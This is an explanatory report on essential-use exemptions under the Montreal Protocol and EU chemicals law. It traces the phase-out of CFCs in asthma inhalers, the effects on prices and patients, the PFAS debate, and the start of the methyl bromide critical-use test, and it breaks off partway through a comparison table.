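# Essential-use exemptions: what remains of a phase-out when substitutes fall short

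## What an essential-use exemption is and how one is granted

On 1 January 1996, a ban on making and importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the spray-can and refrigerator gases that were destroying the ozone layer, took effect in the industrialised countries. People with asthma there kept using inhalers propelled by CFCs, and companies could still legally fill them, because the member states (Parties) of the treaty behind the ban had agreed that inhalers were an essential use. That treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, lets the Parties agree to further production for uses they consider essential.

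An essential-use exemption allows a banned product to continue in a named use that the deciding body judges necessary and for which it sees no acceptable substitute. Governments attach such exemptions to a phase-out, a scheduled legal end to making, trading or using a product, when most users can switch in time but a few cannot. The exemption keeps those few from holding up the ban for everyone or losing something they badly need, but it leaves part of the hazard in place.

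Governments have made comparable exceptions for the fumigant methyl bromide, for DDT against malaria, for mercury in dental fillings and for lead in aviation fuel. In 2026 the US Pentagon faced the same problem with software when it began removing the AI system Claude. Each time, somebody had to decide which uses were necessary, and much depended on who decided and under what rules.

### The test of 1992

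*The Concept of Essential Use* (Garnett and Van Calster, 2021) traces the idea to before the treaty, to 1978, when the US government banned "non-essential" aerosol sprays, a ban that affected nearly $3 billion in sales. Canada and four Nordic countries took similar steps. The term came up again in Copenhagen in November 1992, when the Parties were setting the 1996 end date for CFCs. According to the minutes, delegates discussed how air conditioning might be essential in one setting and a luxury in another, and some argued that people would have to give up luxuries that damaged the environment.

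*Decision IV/25* of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which the Parties adopted at that meeting, sets out the test. To count as essential, a use must be needed for health or safety, or be "critical for the functioning of society", which the Parties took to include cultural and intellectual life. There must also be no available alternative that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment. On a plain reading, a replacement does not rule out an exemption if it is poisonous, or if it works in a laboratory but nobody sells it.

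A use must meet both conditions to qualify. An unnecessary use therefore doesn't qualify even if no other product can do the job, nor does a life-saving use once an adequate substitute is on the market.

Even when a use is essential, new production is allowed only if users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce the use and its emissions, and if banked and recycled stocks cannot supply the substance in sufficient quantity and quality. The condition about stocks mattered from the start. The ban on halons, a family of fire-extinguishing gases, began in 1994, two years before the ban on CFCs. Governments asked for exemptions, but the Parties allowed no production for that year. UNEP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005) records their reasons, which were that alternatives existed for "most" applications and that recycled and banked halon was sufficient. Some users may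 well have had no alternative to halon, but they could draw on existing stocks.

Anyone who already owns CFCs or halons needs no exemption to use them. The ban applies to production and to "consumption", which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports, so using existing stocks doesn't count toward either.

### From application to permit

The procedure takes about a year. A company that makes inhalers, for example, applies to its own government in September or October. Only a state can submit a nomination, so the government decides whether to endorse the request. If it does, the nomination must reach the treaty's secretariat by 31 January. The secretariat passes it to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a standing body of experts, which assigns it to one of six technical committees (the medical one, for inhalers). Committee members read the file, question the government's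 named expert and sometimes visit the factory.

By 30 April the panel either recommends the nomination or reports that it is "unable to recommend" it. A working group of the Parties discusses the report in June or July, and the Parties decide at their annual meeting in the autumn. The government then authorises the company, which still has to find somebody willing to make the substance, because the treaty permits production but does not require it.

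The Parties grant a specific quantity of a specific substance for a specific period. The panel does not evaluate a nomination that leaves out the quantity. UNEP's handbook lists twenty points the applicant should cover, including which alternatives it investigated and why they were inadequate, what it has done to stop leaks, and where it has looked for recycled material. The Parties review the authorised quantity every year and the need itself every two years. In an emergency, the secretariat can release up to 20 tonnes after consulting the panel, without waiting for the next meeting.

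By 2005 the panel had recommended very few uses:

- metered-dose inhalers
- certain cleaning and bonding steps in the manufacture of rocket motors for the Space Shuttle
- laboratory and analytical work
- firefighting with one type of halon in Russia

It had declined to recommend CFCs for servicing refrigeration equipment or for some medical aerosols other than inhalers for asthma and chronic lung disease. Refrigeration matters to health, so need alone was clearly not enough. The laboratory exemption was looser than the others because it covered all countries at once, but the Parties narrowed it as substitutes appeared. From 2002 it no longer covered testing water for oil and grease, testing tar in road-paving materials, or forensic fingerprinting.

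### What can vary

Every part of this design could have been otherwise, and in other phase-outs it is.

Under Decision IV/25, the user requests an exemption, but the other Parties decide whether it is needed, with advice from experts. In a user-judged exemption, the user or the user's own organisation decides this case by case. That is faster, and the user often knows the work best. But the user also bears the burden of switching, while the harm from not switching falls largely on other people, so there is an obvious reason to expect users to judge their own needs generously.

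The Montreal exemption is capped at a stated amount for a stated period, after which the holder must ask again. A legislature can instead exempt a use without limiting the volume, so an exemption that looked small on the day of the ban can grow with demand.

A sunset date is the date on which an exemption ends unless someone renews it. It mainly determines which side must gather a majority. People who want to keep the product need one to renew an exemption that has a sunset date. Without a sunset date, the exemption continues until opponents of the product gather a majority to end it, which they may not do if they are busy or divided.

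Exemption decisions also depend on who must prove that substitutes are lacking or that they exist, because that party loses when the evidence is thin. Under the Montreal procedure, the applicant must show that they are lacking. *Essential use & EU law* (2023), a paper by the environmental law charity ClientEarth, gives an example from 2014, when China asked for 4.57 tonnes of CFCs to make one type of inhaler in the following year. The panel had been prepared to support one last year of supply to ease the transition, but it declined to recommend another because alternatives were available or soon would be.

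An exemption differs from a delay, which also keeps a banned product in use. The treaty gave developing countries until 2010 to end CFC production. Before then, every use could continue there, including hair spray, and these countries did not have to nominate any use or argue that it was necessary.

A phase-down reduces the total supply without ending it or choosing between uses. The Global Atmosphere Division's *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* (1993) lists a CFC limit of 25 percent of baseline from January 1994 and zero from January 1996. If the schedule had stopped at 25 percent, it would have been a phase-down, and the remaining supply would have gone to whoever paid most. Non-compliance is unauthorised production or trade. It may put as much gas into the air as an exempted use, but no official body has assessed the need for it.

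### Measuring what is left

The residue of a phase-out is the use that legally continues under exemptions, measured where possible as a share of use before the ban. If a country bans a solvent but exempts two of its uses, for example, the residue is the amount still legally used for those two purposes.

| Use of the solvent | Tonnes in the year before the ban | Tonnes a year under exemptions | Share remaining |
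|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning metal parts | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| Making medical devices | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Laboratory tests | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| All uses | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

The residue is 60 divided by 1,000, or 6 percent. The ban therefore removed 94 percent of the solvent, though a maker of medical devices could truthfully report that hardly anything had changed. Both measures are useful, but a comparison between phase-outs goes wrong if it mixes the total reduction with the effect on one kind of user.

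Over ten years, use at this level adds up to 600 tonnes, about as much as the country used in seven months before the ban. The share that escapes into the air depends on the use. A sealed industrial process may leak very little, while an inhaler releases all of its propellant.

The accounting rules can also make the residue look smaller than it is. If the device makers take 18 of their 48 tonnes from old stock, new production falls to 42 tonnes and the residue appears to be 4.2 percent, even though the factories use as much as before.

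The Montreal Protocol itself has a much larger gap of this kind. In 1990 the Parties changed the definition of "production" to leave out substances used as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. They assumed that factories converted practically all feedstock and let almost none escape. *Narrow or Eliminate The Feedstock Exemption* (Andersen and Ferris, 2026) argues that this assumption was wrong, and cites research by Stefan Reimann and colleagues that found feedstock emissions will delay the ozone layer's recovery by about 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11.

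Andersen and Ferris are campaigning to change the rules, and they sharply criticize the fluorocarbon industry in their slides. But the estimate of the delay comes from atmospheric scientists, and it means that counting only essential-use exemptions would have missed a large source of continuing damage. Andersen and Ferris propose shrinking the feedstock exemption and letting anyone with a really important product apply for an ordinary, time-limited essential-use exemption.

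### The idea moves to Europe

For two decades after Copenhagen, the concept had little influence outside the ozone treaty. Regulators had settled on risk analysis, which estimates the harmful dose of each substance separately and sets limits accordingly. Garnett and Van Calster date the shift to this method in the United States to a 1980 Supreme Court decision on benzene, and the European Union followed. Because the method needs good data on each substance, it works poorly for PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that repel water and grease and break down so slowly that newspapers call them "forever chemicals".

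In 2019 a group of scientists proposed to start from the uses instead. Cousins, Goldenman and colleagues (2019), in *The concept of essential use for determining when uses of PFASs can be phased out*, took the two conditions of Decision IV/25 and sorted the uses of PFAS into three classes:

- Non-essential uses are "nice to have" and exist mainly because there is a market for them. Dental floss, ski wax and water-repellent surfer shorts are the examples. Governments can ban these even where no alternative exists.
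- Substitutable uses do something important, but an alternative now does it well enough. Cousins and colleagues put most firefighting foams here, along with certain water-resistant textiles.
- Essential uses are necessary and have no established alternative yet, as with certain medical devices and protective clothing for workers. The paper insists that this status is temporary and that the search for alternatives must go on.

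The line between essential and non-essential uses is not sharp, as Cousins and colleagues concede. Some buyers need a stain-proof jacket, while others merely find it convenient. The need for fluorinated foam on large fuel fires was also still in dispute. Civilian airports and some other countries' armed forces had already switched to fluorine-free foams, but the US military could not, because its own technical standard required fluorinated chemistry as well as a certain level of performance. A use can therefore look essential because a specification requires the old substance. In cosmetics, by contrast, L'Oréal, H&M and other brands quickly announced phase-outs after a Swedish campaign group publicised the PFAS in some products, which suggests that the chemicals served little important purpose there.

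Critics objected to judging a chemical by its end use. Food Packaging Forum's *Essential use concept to aid PFAS phase out* quotes the objection that the fluoropolymers in dental floss and medical devices are inert and pose no significant toxicity concern in either product. If so, it makes little sense to call one use essential and the other not. But this objection is about whether the ban should cover fluoropolymers at all. Cousins and colleagues think it should because widespread release of any PFAS, including polymers, leads to irreversible contamination.

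The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, promised its own criteria in 2020 and published them in April 2024 as *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept in EU legislation*. They keep the two-part structure. The use must be necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and there must be no acceptable alternatives. The criteria apply only to "most harmful substances", a list of hazard classes that includes carcinogens, hormone disruptors and chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

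The Commission also defined terms that the Montreal Parties had left open. Properties that only provide convenience, leisure, decoration or luxury should normally not count as necessary. Whether a use is essential depends on context, so a substance might be essential in an operating-theatre lamp but not in a living-room lamp. An acceptable alternative must be safer and perform at a level "that society can accept", which may be lower than what users have now. Exemptions should normally have a time limit, and the authorities can demand a substitution plan.

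ClientEarth had been pressing for that lower standard of performance. Its complaint concerns REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, which lets companies apply to keep using a listed substance but has never set how much loss of performance is tolerable. Applicants therefore argue that a substitute must perform as well as the old substance, and ClientEarth says the authorities mostly accepted their claims, even undocumented ones about what customers prefer. The accompanying cost-benefit analysis counts jobs and sales as a gain to society, whatever the product is for.

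ClientEarth concludes that case-by-case economic tests protect business as usual. It would first ask whether anyone needs the end product in that form. For example, studying how plastic particles in shampoo remove grease is pointless when plenty of shampoos work without them. Under its proposal, exemptions would last at most ten years and carry a fee that rises every year. The charity takes a side in this debate and relies partly on its own earlier reports, but the gap it identifies in REACH is real, and the Commission's text partly fills it.

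The Chemical Industries Association, the British trade body, asks who decides what society needs. It expects assessments to differ between countries and governments, and warns that the extra step could lengthen procedures. It adds that a use that looks trivial today may matter later or in an emergency.

The question identifies a weakness in the Commission's approach, which leaves it to future laws to name the deciding body. But it can be answered. The Montreal Parties did so in 1992 with a panel and a vote, and the association itself proposes an official decision-making panel. The association's concern about supply is harder to answer. If a ban removes the non-essential uses, production for the essential ones may no longer be profitable. The maker of the invented solvent above would see its sales drop from 1,000 tonnes to 60, and might reasonably close the plant.

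In April 2024 the European Commission stated that no EU legislation defined essential uses, and that the concept has legal effect only when legislators write it into a specific act. Some laws contain similar provisions. The biocides regulation, for instance, allows substances it would otherwise exclude when they are essential to control a serious danger.

The proposed EU-wide restriction of PFAS is a major test of the essential-use concept, but in 2026 it was still being assessed on the older economic criteria. According to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, the socio-economic committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) supported exemptions in its March draft where alternatives are not yet available and where cost-benefit analysis justifies them. This is the REACH test that ClientEarth objects to. Definition is also a problem, because persistence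 is the main property all PFAS share and, as the Chemical Industries Association points out, persistence alone does not make a chemical "most harmful" under the 2024 criteria.

ECHA's two committees also differ in emphasis. White & Case's *Europe's PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* explains that the risk committee prefers a full restriction, while the national authorities that drafted the proposal wanted many exemptions. Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026) reports the risk committee's estimate that a comprehensive restriction could cut PFAS emissions by about 96 percent over 30 years, and its warning that exemptions mean continued emissions. Most planned exemptions have time limits, though a few may not.

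The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. The formal evaluation had by then lasted almost five and a half years, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Slides by ECHA (2026) show that eight sectors, including military and some medical applications, did not receive their own detailed assessment. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the Commission's legislative proposal is due in early 2027.

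## CFC propellants in asthma inhalers

The exemption for CFC inhalers began with the 1996 ban and has since ended, while the EU is still deciding how to treat PFAS. The Parties granted the last exempt quantity of CFCs for 2015. Over those two decades, drug companies redesigned most of the world's inhalers, and many patients ended up paying more for a drug they had taken for years.

### How an inhaler works and why the gas was hard to replace

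A metered-dose inhaler is a small pressurised can that holds a drug mixed into liquefied gas. When the patient presses it, a valve releases a measured amount. The liquid boils away almost at once, leaving a mist of fine drug particles that the patient inhales. Particle size matters because, as UNEP's *2010 Report of the Medical Technical Options Committee* (2010) explains, large particles settle in the mouth and throat, where they do no good, while very small ones pass through the lungs into the bloodstream or are exhaled.

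CFC-12 generally supplied the pressure, and CFC-11 or CFC-114 dissolved or suspended the drug, according to the European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered dose inhalers* (1998). CFC-11 also made manufacturing easier. Because it boils at about 24°C, workers could handle it as an ordinary liquid, mixing in the drug and filling the cans before forcing in the CFC-12 under pressure.

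Inhaler manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), mainly HFC-134a, which contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer. But no acceptable HFC is liquid at room temperature, so manufacturers had to find new ways to fill the cans. The additives that kept drug particles from clumping in CFCs dissolve poorly in HFC-134a, and chemists often had to add alcohol or find another formulation. Engineers also had to replace valves and rubber seals, because seals that worked with CFCs could swell or leak in the new mixture.

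Any of these changes could alter the dose or the size of the particles. Regulators therefore assessed each reformulated inhaler much as they would a new drug, requiring fresh evidence of safety, efficacy and quality. The HFCs themselves also went through long toxicity tests. UNEP puts the development cost at well over $2 billion. The first HFC inhaler reached British patients in 1994. It contained salbutamol (albuterol in the United States), the common drug for relieving an asthma attack.

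Dry-powder inhalers, which need no propellant gas, were another option. In 1998 they and a few other devices made up only about 20 percent of prescribed inhalers in Europe, but the share of dry powder was as high as 85 percent in parts of Scandinavia and the Netherlands. But patients have to breathe in hard to draw out the powder. UNEP cites an estimate that up to 30 percent of elderly people with chronic lung disease could not do this well enough with common devices, and small children have the same difficulty. Many users of CFC inhalers, though certainly not all, could therefore have managed without them in 1996.

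### The quantities

In the late 1990s, manufacturers used about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year to fill some 500 million inhalers, or about 20 grams each. This remaining use was around 1 percent of world CFC production in the mid-1980s, which was roughly a million tonnes a year.

| Year | Where | Tonnes of CFCs for inhalers | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | World | 10,000 | Use |
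| 1997 | Europe | 6,635 | Use |
| 1999 | United States | 2,645 | Use, at its peak |
| 2005 | United States | 1,902 | Amount the Parties authorised |
| 2005 | United States | 1,820 | Amount the government allocated |
| 2009 | United States | 339 | Use |
| 2009 | World | 2,300 | Use |
| 2014 | China and Russia | 447 | Amount the Parties authorised |
| 2015 | China | 183 | Amount the Parties authorised |

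The figures for the 1990s come from the European Commission, except for the American peak. That peak and the figure for use in 2009 come from UNEP. The 2005 figures come from a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005). The last two rows come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXV/2* and *Decision XXVI/2*.

The Commission's figures are not fully consistent. Europe made about 200 million inhalers in 1997, which implies 33 grams of CFCs in each, well above the world average, so at least one of the round figures is probably wrong. But the overall decline is not in doubt. UNEP (2016) announced that more than 98 percent of the CFCs in inhalers had been eliminated, which agrees with a fall from 10,000 tonnes to 183.

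Authorised amounts can differ from actual use because companies also held stocks of CFCs. Stocks in the United States were almost 3,000 tonnes at the end of 2005, more than one and a half times that year's allocation, so the cap was evidently not very tight at that point.

### How the exemption closed

The exemption for inhalers lasted longer than almost everyone expected. In 1997 the treaty's expert panel thought most of the switch in developed countries might be over by 2000, with "minimal need" for CFCs by 2005, according to the Ozone Secretariat's text of Decision IX/19. The European Commission expected the EU to need none by 2003.

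Governments had to renew the exemption every year. The US requested its 2005 allocation in January 2003. After the Parties approved 1,902 tonnes, the EPA asked manufacturers how many inhalers they planned to make, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worked out how much CFC they needed. The EPA then divided 1,820 tonnes among the companies, in a rule it completed only in August 2005. It refused the drug company Aventis extra CFCs for inhalers to be sold abroad, because neither agency knew whether the importing countries considered those inhalers essential.

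This procedure cut the quantity by about 4 percent without reopening the question of whether the CFCs were needed. When the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected in 2004 to further CFCs for albuterol, the EPA replied that it could not treat the drug as non-essential until the FDA had removed it from its own list of essential uses.

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which already sold a CFC-free albuterol inhaler, also pressed for tighter limits. It wanted the EPA to refuse CFCs to companies that were not working on alternatives, and to subtract any stock beyond one year's supply. GSK had a commercial interest in narrowing the exemption, since it had paid for reformulation and was competing with cheap CFC generics.

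GSK based part of its case on a 1996 decision. UNEP's *Review of essential-use decisions* (2008) reproduces the text, under which governments "will request" that companies seeking CFCs show research on alternatives, teach doctors and patients about them, and package the new inhalers differently from the old. The EPA pointed out that the decision only required governments to ask for this information and gave them no ground for refusing a company that could not provide it. GSK's point about stocks had more support, because in late 2005 the Parties told governments to take existing stocks into account so that no manufacturer kept more than a year's supply.

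By then the Parties had adopted a much stricter rule. The preamble to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/5*, from their 2003 meeting in Nairobi, cites the panel's conclusion that developing, registering and launching CFC-free inhalers would not bring about a full switch unless governments also acted. The Parties therefore decided that from their 2005 meeting onward, a developed country would receive no CFCs for any inhaler unless it had submitted a plan to end its own use of CFC inhalers containing only salbutamol. The plan had to give a specific date after which the country would stop requesting CFCs for those inhalers. In 2008 the Parties extended the rule to developing countries, with a deadline in 2009.

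Salbutamol was a sensible place to start, because CFC-free versions were already on sale in most developed countries. The penalty was also well designed, because a government without a plan stood to lose its CFCs for every other inhaler drug too, including those that still had no substitute.

### Taking drugs off the American list

In the United States, the FDA had to set the date. Its 1978 ban on CFC sprays had listed five essential uses, one of which covered inhalers like albuterol's. The rule included a procedure for adding uses but none for removing them, and the FDA kept adding them until 1996. The agency first outlined a removal procedure in 1997, received almost 10,000 comments on it, and issued the final version in 2002.

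The FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designations*, published in April 2005, applied the new procedure to albuterol. The FDA had to establish four things:

- CFC-free products with the same drug were on the market, for the same condition and with about the same convenience. For albuterol the FDA looked for more than one.
- Manufacturers could make enough of them.
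- Adequate data existed on how they performed in ordinary use by American patients.
- The alternatives would adequately serve patients who had a medical need for the old product.

Two CFC-free albuterol inhalers had been on sale for more than three years when the FDA set 31 December 2008 as the last day for selling the CFC versions. The agency said its rule was also meant to provide the date that Decision XV/5 required. That treaty deadline was months away, so it very likely influenced the timing.

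None of the four conditions mentions price, though it is hard to see how an inhaler adequately serves a patient who cannot afford it.

A second rule, in April 2010, removed seven more products:

| Drug | End of essential status |
|---|---|
| Metaproterenol, nedocromil | June 2010 |
| Triamcinolone, cromolyn | 31 December 2010 |
| Flunisolide | 30 June 2011 |
| Pirbuterol; albuterol combined with ipratropium | 31 December 2013 |

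Three odd entries stayed on the FDA's list of essential uses after this: an atropine inhaler, a sterile talc spray for use inside the chest, and certain anaesthetic sprays. The US had never asked the Parties for CFCs for any of them, and UNEP notes that all three had common CFC-free alternatives. There was therefore no longer any real case for listing them as essential.

European governments also considered the drugs one at a time, with member states declaring individual active ingredients non-essential as replacements became available. The Commission's strategy based the required number of alternatives on how widely patients used a product.

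### The last batch

As demand fell, it became harder to keep a factory running for the remaining users. The Parties asked their panel to study "limited campaign production", meaning one last large run of very pure CFCs that inhaler makers could store and use up. TEAP (2009), the panel's report on the subject, reports as background that some developing countries that made their own inhalers feared economic losses, and that they might need more CFCs for inhalers than the treaty allowed them for all uses combined.

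It was hard to choose a production run large enough to keep patients supplied with medicine but not so large that somebody would have to pay to destroy the surplus. By 2010 UNEP's medical committee was advising caution because the switch away from CFCs was moving quickly. Stocks in the United States and Venezuela came to about 951 tonnes of the two most useful CFCs, which might cover the needs of 2010 to 2012. The committee thought that, with careful management, only China would have to make more, for itself and for Russia.

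Buyers from these stocks paid $12 to $16 a kilogram, compared with $4 to $5 before. UNEP hoped the increase would encourage companies to switch. Each inhaler used 20 grams, so the increase added less than 25 cents to its cost. This probably had little effect in rich countries and a larger effect where patients bought the cheapest inhaler they could find.

### Which countries came last

By 2010 every developed country except Russia and the United States had stopped using CFCs in inhalers, and the United States had only a few products left. The general ban on CFCs took effect in developing countries that year, so their inhaler makers needed exemptions for the first time. These makers had used about 1,700 tonnes of CFCs in 2009, nearly three-quarters of the world total.

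The main obstacle in developing countries was cost. HFC inhalers from multinational companies were often more expensive than locally made CFC inhalers, and poor patients could not afford them. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which pays to help these countries switch from CFCs, approved $52.2 million for inhaler projects. Local factories then began to make affordable HFC inhalers, and several countries completed the phase-out early. India needed no CFCs from 2011 onward. Iran withdrew its request for CFCs for 2011 after its only locally owned manufacturer produced its first HFC batches.

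In Russia, two domestic companies made CFC salbutamol inhalers, the cheapest on the market, and used about 240 tonnes of CFCs a year from 2007 to 2009. An international programme had paid for Russia to phase out CFCs in other products during the 1990s, but it did not cover inhalers. The two companies developed HFC versions with their own money but lacked the $4 to $6 million they needed for equipment. Experts who visited in February 2010 found that patients were very sensitive to inhaler prices, so imports were not an easy solution.

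The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, eventually agreed to prepare a project, planned for completion at the end of 2012, but it ran late. When the Parties authorised 212 tonnes for 2014, they recorded their concern about the delay and welcomed Russia's promise not to ask again. Russia had gone on using more than 200 tonnes a year because it lacked a sum that was tiny compared with the $2 billion the industry had spent on reformulation.

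China's use of CFCs in inhalers was growing by 15 to 30 percent a year while most other countries were cutting theirs, and it could make its own CFCs, so a shortage elsewhere put no pressure on it. In 2010 it planned to finish its phase-out in 2016. The Parties authorised 235 tonnes for China for 2014 and 183 for 2015, and no country received an authorisation for inhalers after that.

Russia held a parallel exemption to use CFC-113, a cleaning solvent, in its aerospace industry. The Ozone Secretariat's *Essential uses* lists seven decisions on it, from the Parties' 2006 meeting to their 2014 meeting. Here too, the Parties renewed the exemption for short periods until the requests stopped.

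The Ozone Secretariat recorded that a speaker at the Parties' 2016 meeting congratulated them on the final phase-out of CFCs, including those in inhalers. UNEP's *2018 Assessment Report* concluded that the switch happened worldwide "without significant adverse impact to human health". This conclusion came from the expert committee that had advised on the process, so it is not wholly independent. American law still allows companies to apply for an essential-use exemption, according to the EPA's *Exemptions for Essential Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons for Metered-Dose Inhalers*, but all the former uses have moved to other products.

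### What American patients paid

Generic CFC albuterol inhalers had been on the US market since 1995. The HFC inhalers were new products with their own patents, and the FDA did not approve a generic version of any of them until 2020. When sales of CFC albuterol inhalers ended at the close of 2008, patients lost the cheaper generics and could buy only brand-name inhalers.

*JAMA Internal Medicine*'s editors wrote in 2015 that the price of an inhaler had risen from about $13 for a generic to more than $50. They called the ecological benefit of switching from CFC to HFA propellants unclear and the benefit to drug companies undeniable, according to OINDPnews' *JAMA Internal Medicine articles on the impact of the CFC to HFA* (2015).

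Insured patients did not pay the whole increase. Harvard Medical School's *Out of Breath and Out of Pocket* describes a study by Anupam Jena, a physician and economist at Harvard, and his colleagues, who examined private insurance claims from 2004 to 2010 for more than 140,000 people with asthma in 77 health plans. Patients paid an average of $13.60 out of pocket per albuterol prescription in 2004 and $25.00 just after the ban. The average had fallen to $21.00 by the end of 2010. Insurers must have paid much of the rest, and presumably passed it on in premiums.

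Total use of albuterol inhalers declined steadily over those years. Use of generic CFC inhalers fell steeply after late 2006, but increased use of HFC inhalers offset almost all of that decline. In models that adjusted for age, sex and other illnesses, a $10 increase in cost per prescription lowered use by an estimated 0.92 percentage points among adults and 0.54 among children. It had no detectable effect on hospital stays, emergency visits or outpatient visits for asthma.

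A study in which everyone faces the same ban cannot easily separate the ban's effects from those of other changes at the time. *Impact of Copayment Changes on Children's Albuterol Inhaler Use and Costs* (Galbraith, Fung and colleagues, 2016) compared two groups of children aged 4 to 17 across four health plans from 2007 to 2010. Two plans charged families the higher brand-name fee for the new inhalers, while the other two kept the fee at the generic level. All the children had to change propellant, so any difference between the groups should mainly reflect the fee.

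Changes in the children's use did not differ significantly between families facing the higher fee and those in the comparison plans. Families facing the higher fee paid $6.11 more a month for each child using albuterol, compared with $0.36 more in the comparison plans, although cost data came from only two of the four plans.

Together, the two studies make it fairly unlikely that the ban caused serious harm to insured Americans. Neither study covered uninsured people, who faced the full price increase from about $13 to more than $50 and were the most likely to ration their inhalers. This is the largest gap in the evidence, and it makes UNEP's conclusion about human health less secure for the United States than it sounds.

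Critics also argued that the sacrifice achieved little. The Harvard article cites an estimate from the magazine *Mother Jones* that inhalers accounted for less than a thousandth of CFC emissions. That may well be right, but emissions at the time came largely from old refrigerators and insulating foam, and almost any exempted use would look small by comparison. The timing is easier to criticize, because patients would have avoided much of the extra cost if the FDA had waited for the first HFC generics. But the US would then have needed CFCs from the Parties for another decade.

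### Primatene Mist

Primatene Mist, an inhaler containing epinephrine (adrenaline), was the only asthma inhaler that Americans could buy without a prescription. The FDA also ended its essential-use status, and sales stopped at the end of 2011. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group critical of the ban, wrote that the manufacturer did not want to reformulate the inhaler and that patients now needed a prescription for every asthma inhaler.

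That account was incomplete. Amphastar, which had acquired the brand in 2008, developed an HFC version. The FDA first rejected it, then approved it for sale without a prescription in November 2018. For about seven years, people without a doctor or insurance had no legal inhaler to buy over the counter. The product could be replaced, but its replacement was not ready when the exemption ended, and the FDA did not extend the date.

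### The replacement gas becomes the next problem

HFCs spare the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. According to a European Union submission to the Ozone Secretariat, a tonne of HFC-134a has the same warming effect over a century as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-227ea, which a minority of inhalers contain, has the same effect as 3,220 tonnes.

The switch from CFCs to HFCs still helped the climate, because CFCs are even stronger greenhouse gases. UNEP roughly estimated in 2010 that an HFC inhaler had about a tenth of the climate impact of a CFC inhaler, and a dry-powder inhaler about a hundredth. But production of HFC inhalers has grown fast, from about 250 million a year around 2010 to 800 million in 2018. Manufacturers used some 11,500 tonnes of HFCs in 2018, more than the tonnage of CFCs they used in the late 1990s. UNEP equates the emissions with about 18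 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2016 inhalers accounted for about 2 percent of the warming effect of all HFC emissions.

The Parties brought HFCs under the treaty in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment, a phase-down that lets each country choose which uses to cut first. Inhalers therefore need no essential-use exemption this time, but their manufacturers must compete with air conditioner makers and other users for a shrinking supply.

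Companies are testing two successors: HFC-152a, which has a global warming potential of 124, and HFO-1234ze(E), whose potential is only slightly more than 1. Changing the gas again means repeating much of the earlier work. The review *Metered dose inhalers in the transition to low GWP propellants* (2023) explains that HFC-152a, for example, produces larger particles than HFC-134a because it has a lower vapour pressure and a higher surface tension.

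At the end of 2025, at least nine companies were developing inhalers with the new gases, split about evenly between HFO-1234ze(E) and HFC-152a, according to *Significant progress for the introduction of lower GWP propellants in Metered Dose* (2025) by EFCTC, a fluorocarbon industry group. By then, the British medicines regulator had approved a three-drug inhaler that uses HFO-1234ze(E). The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA approves first lower-carbon pressurised metered dose inhalers for asthma* (2026) reports that on 21 July 2026 the regulator approved two strengths of Clenil Modulite, a preventive steroid inhaler, with HFC-152a. The drug and the recommended doses stay the same. Pharmafile's *MHRA approves first lower-carbon beclometasone inhalers for asthma* (2026) reported that the British launch was due later in 2026.

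Ventolin, GSK's salbutamol inhaler, could matter more because of its scale. GSK announced positive results from final-stage trials of an HFC-152a version in October 2025 and expected to launch it from 2026 if regulators approved it, according to Copley Scientific, which sells inhaler-testing equipment. The company puts worldwide sales of salbutamol inhalers at around 300 million a year.

HFO-1234ze(E), the propellant with the smallest effect on the climate, counts as a PFAS under the OECD's definition, and the EU is now trying to restrict that family of chemicals.

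In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/6*, adopted in 2024, the Parties agreed that access to inhalers should be protected from "critical shortages and abrupt price increases", and invited manufacturing countries to report how they were applying the lessons of the earlier switch. They set no end date for HFCs in inhalers and encouraged one another to return to the question by 2027.

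## Methyl bromide: a looser test under the same treaty

Methyl bromide is a poisonous, colourless gas that farmers use to fumigate soil and that millers and exporters use to kill insects in buildings and cargo. It also destroys ozone, so the Parties added it to the Montreal Protocol in 1992. They then wrote a separate exemption test for it, looser than the one they used to limit exempt CFCs to inhalers and a few other uses. For 2005, the first year after the phase-out in developed countries, they authorised 16,050 tonnes of methyl bromide.

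### One gas, many substitutes

Before planting, contractors inject methyl bromide into the ground and cover the field with plastic sheets. The EPA lists insects, weeds, rodents, pathogens and nematodes (tiny worms) among the gas's targets, so a grower can treat a field without knowing which of these it contains. *Phasing out Methyl Bromide in developing countries* names strawberries, tomatoes, peppers, cut flowers and tobacco seedlings as typical crops. The gas also clears insects from grain, dried fruit, warehouses and flour mills.

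Each substitute does part of this work. Chloropicrin, another soil fumigant, works well against soil diseases, but growers facing stubborn weeds needed more methyl bromide in the mixture. Phosphine protects stored grain, though the traditional tablets take days to release it and insects in parts of Türkiye have become resistant. Heat works for mills and wooden packaging, and hydrogen cyanide for bananas and pineapples. Some growers have stopped fumigating and use steam, grafted plants or trays without soil.

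A substitute that works on one farm may fail on another with different soil, weather or pests. It also needs official approval. The United States' *2003 Nomination for a Critical Use Exemption for Methyl Bromide* (2003) put the average government review of a new pesticide at about 38 months, after seven to ten years of work by the manufacturer.

### Market disruption instead of necessity

The Parties adopted the critical-use test in 1997. The text is in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, and it differs from the essential-use test of Decision IV/25 in several ways:

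| | Essential use | Critical use |
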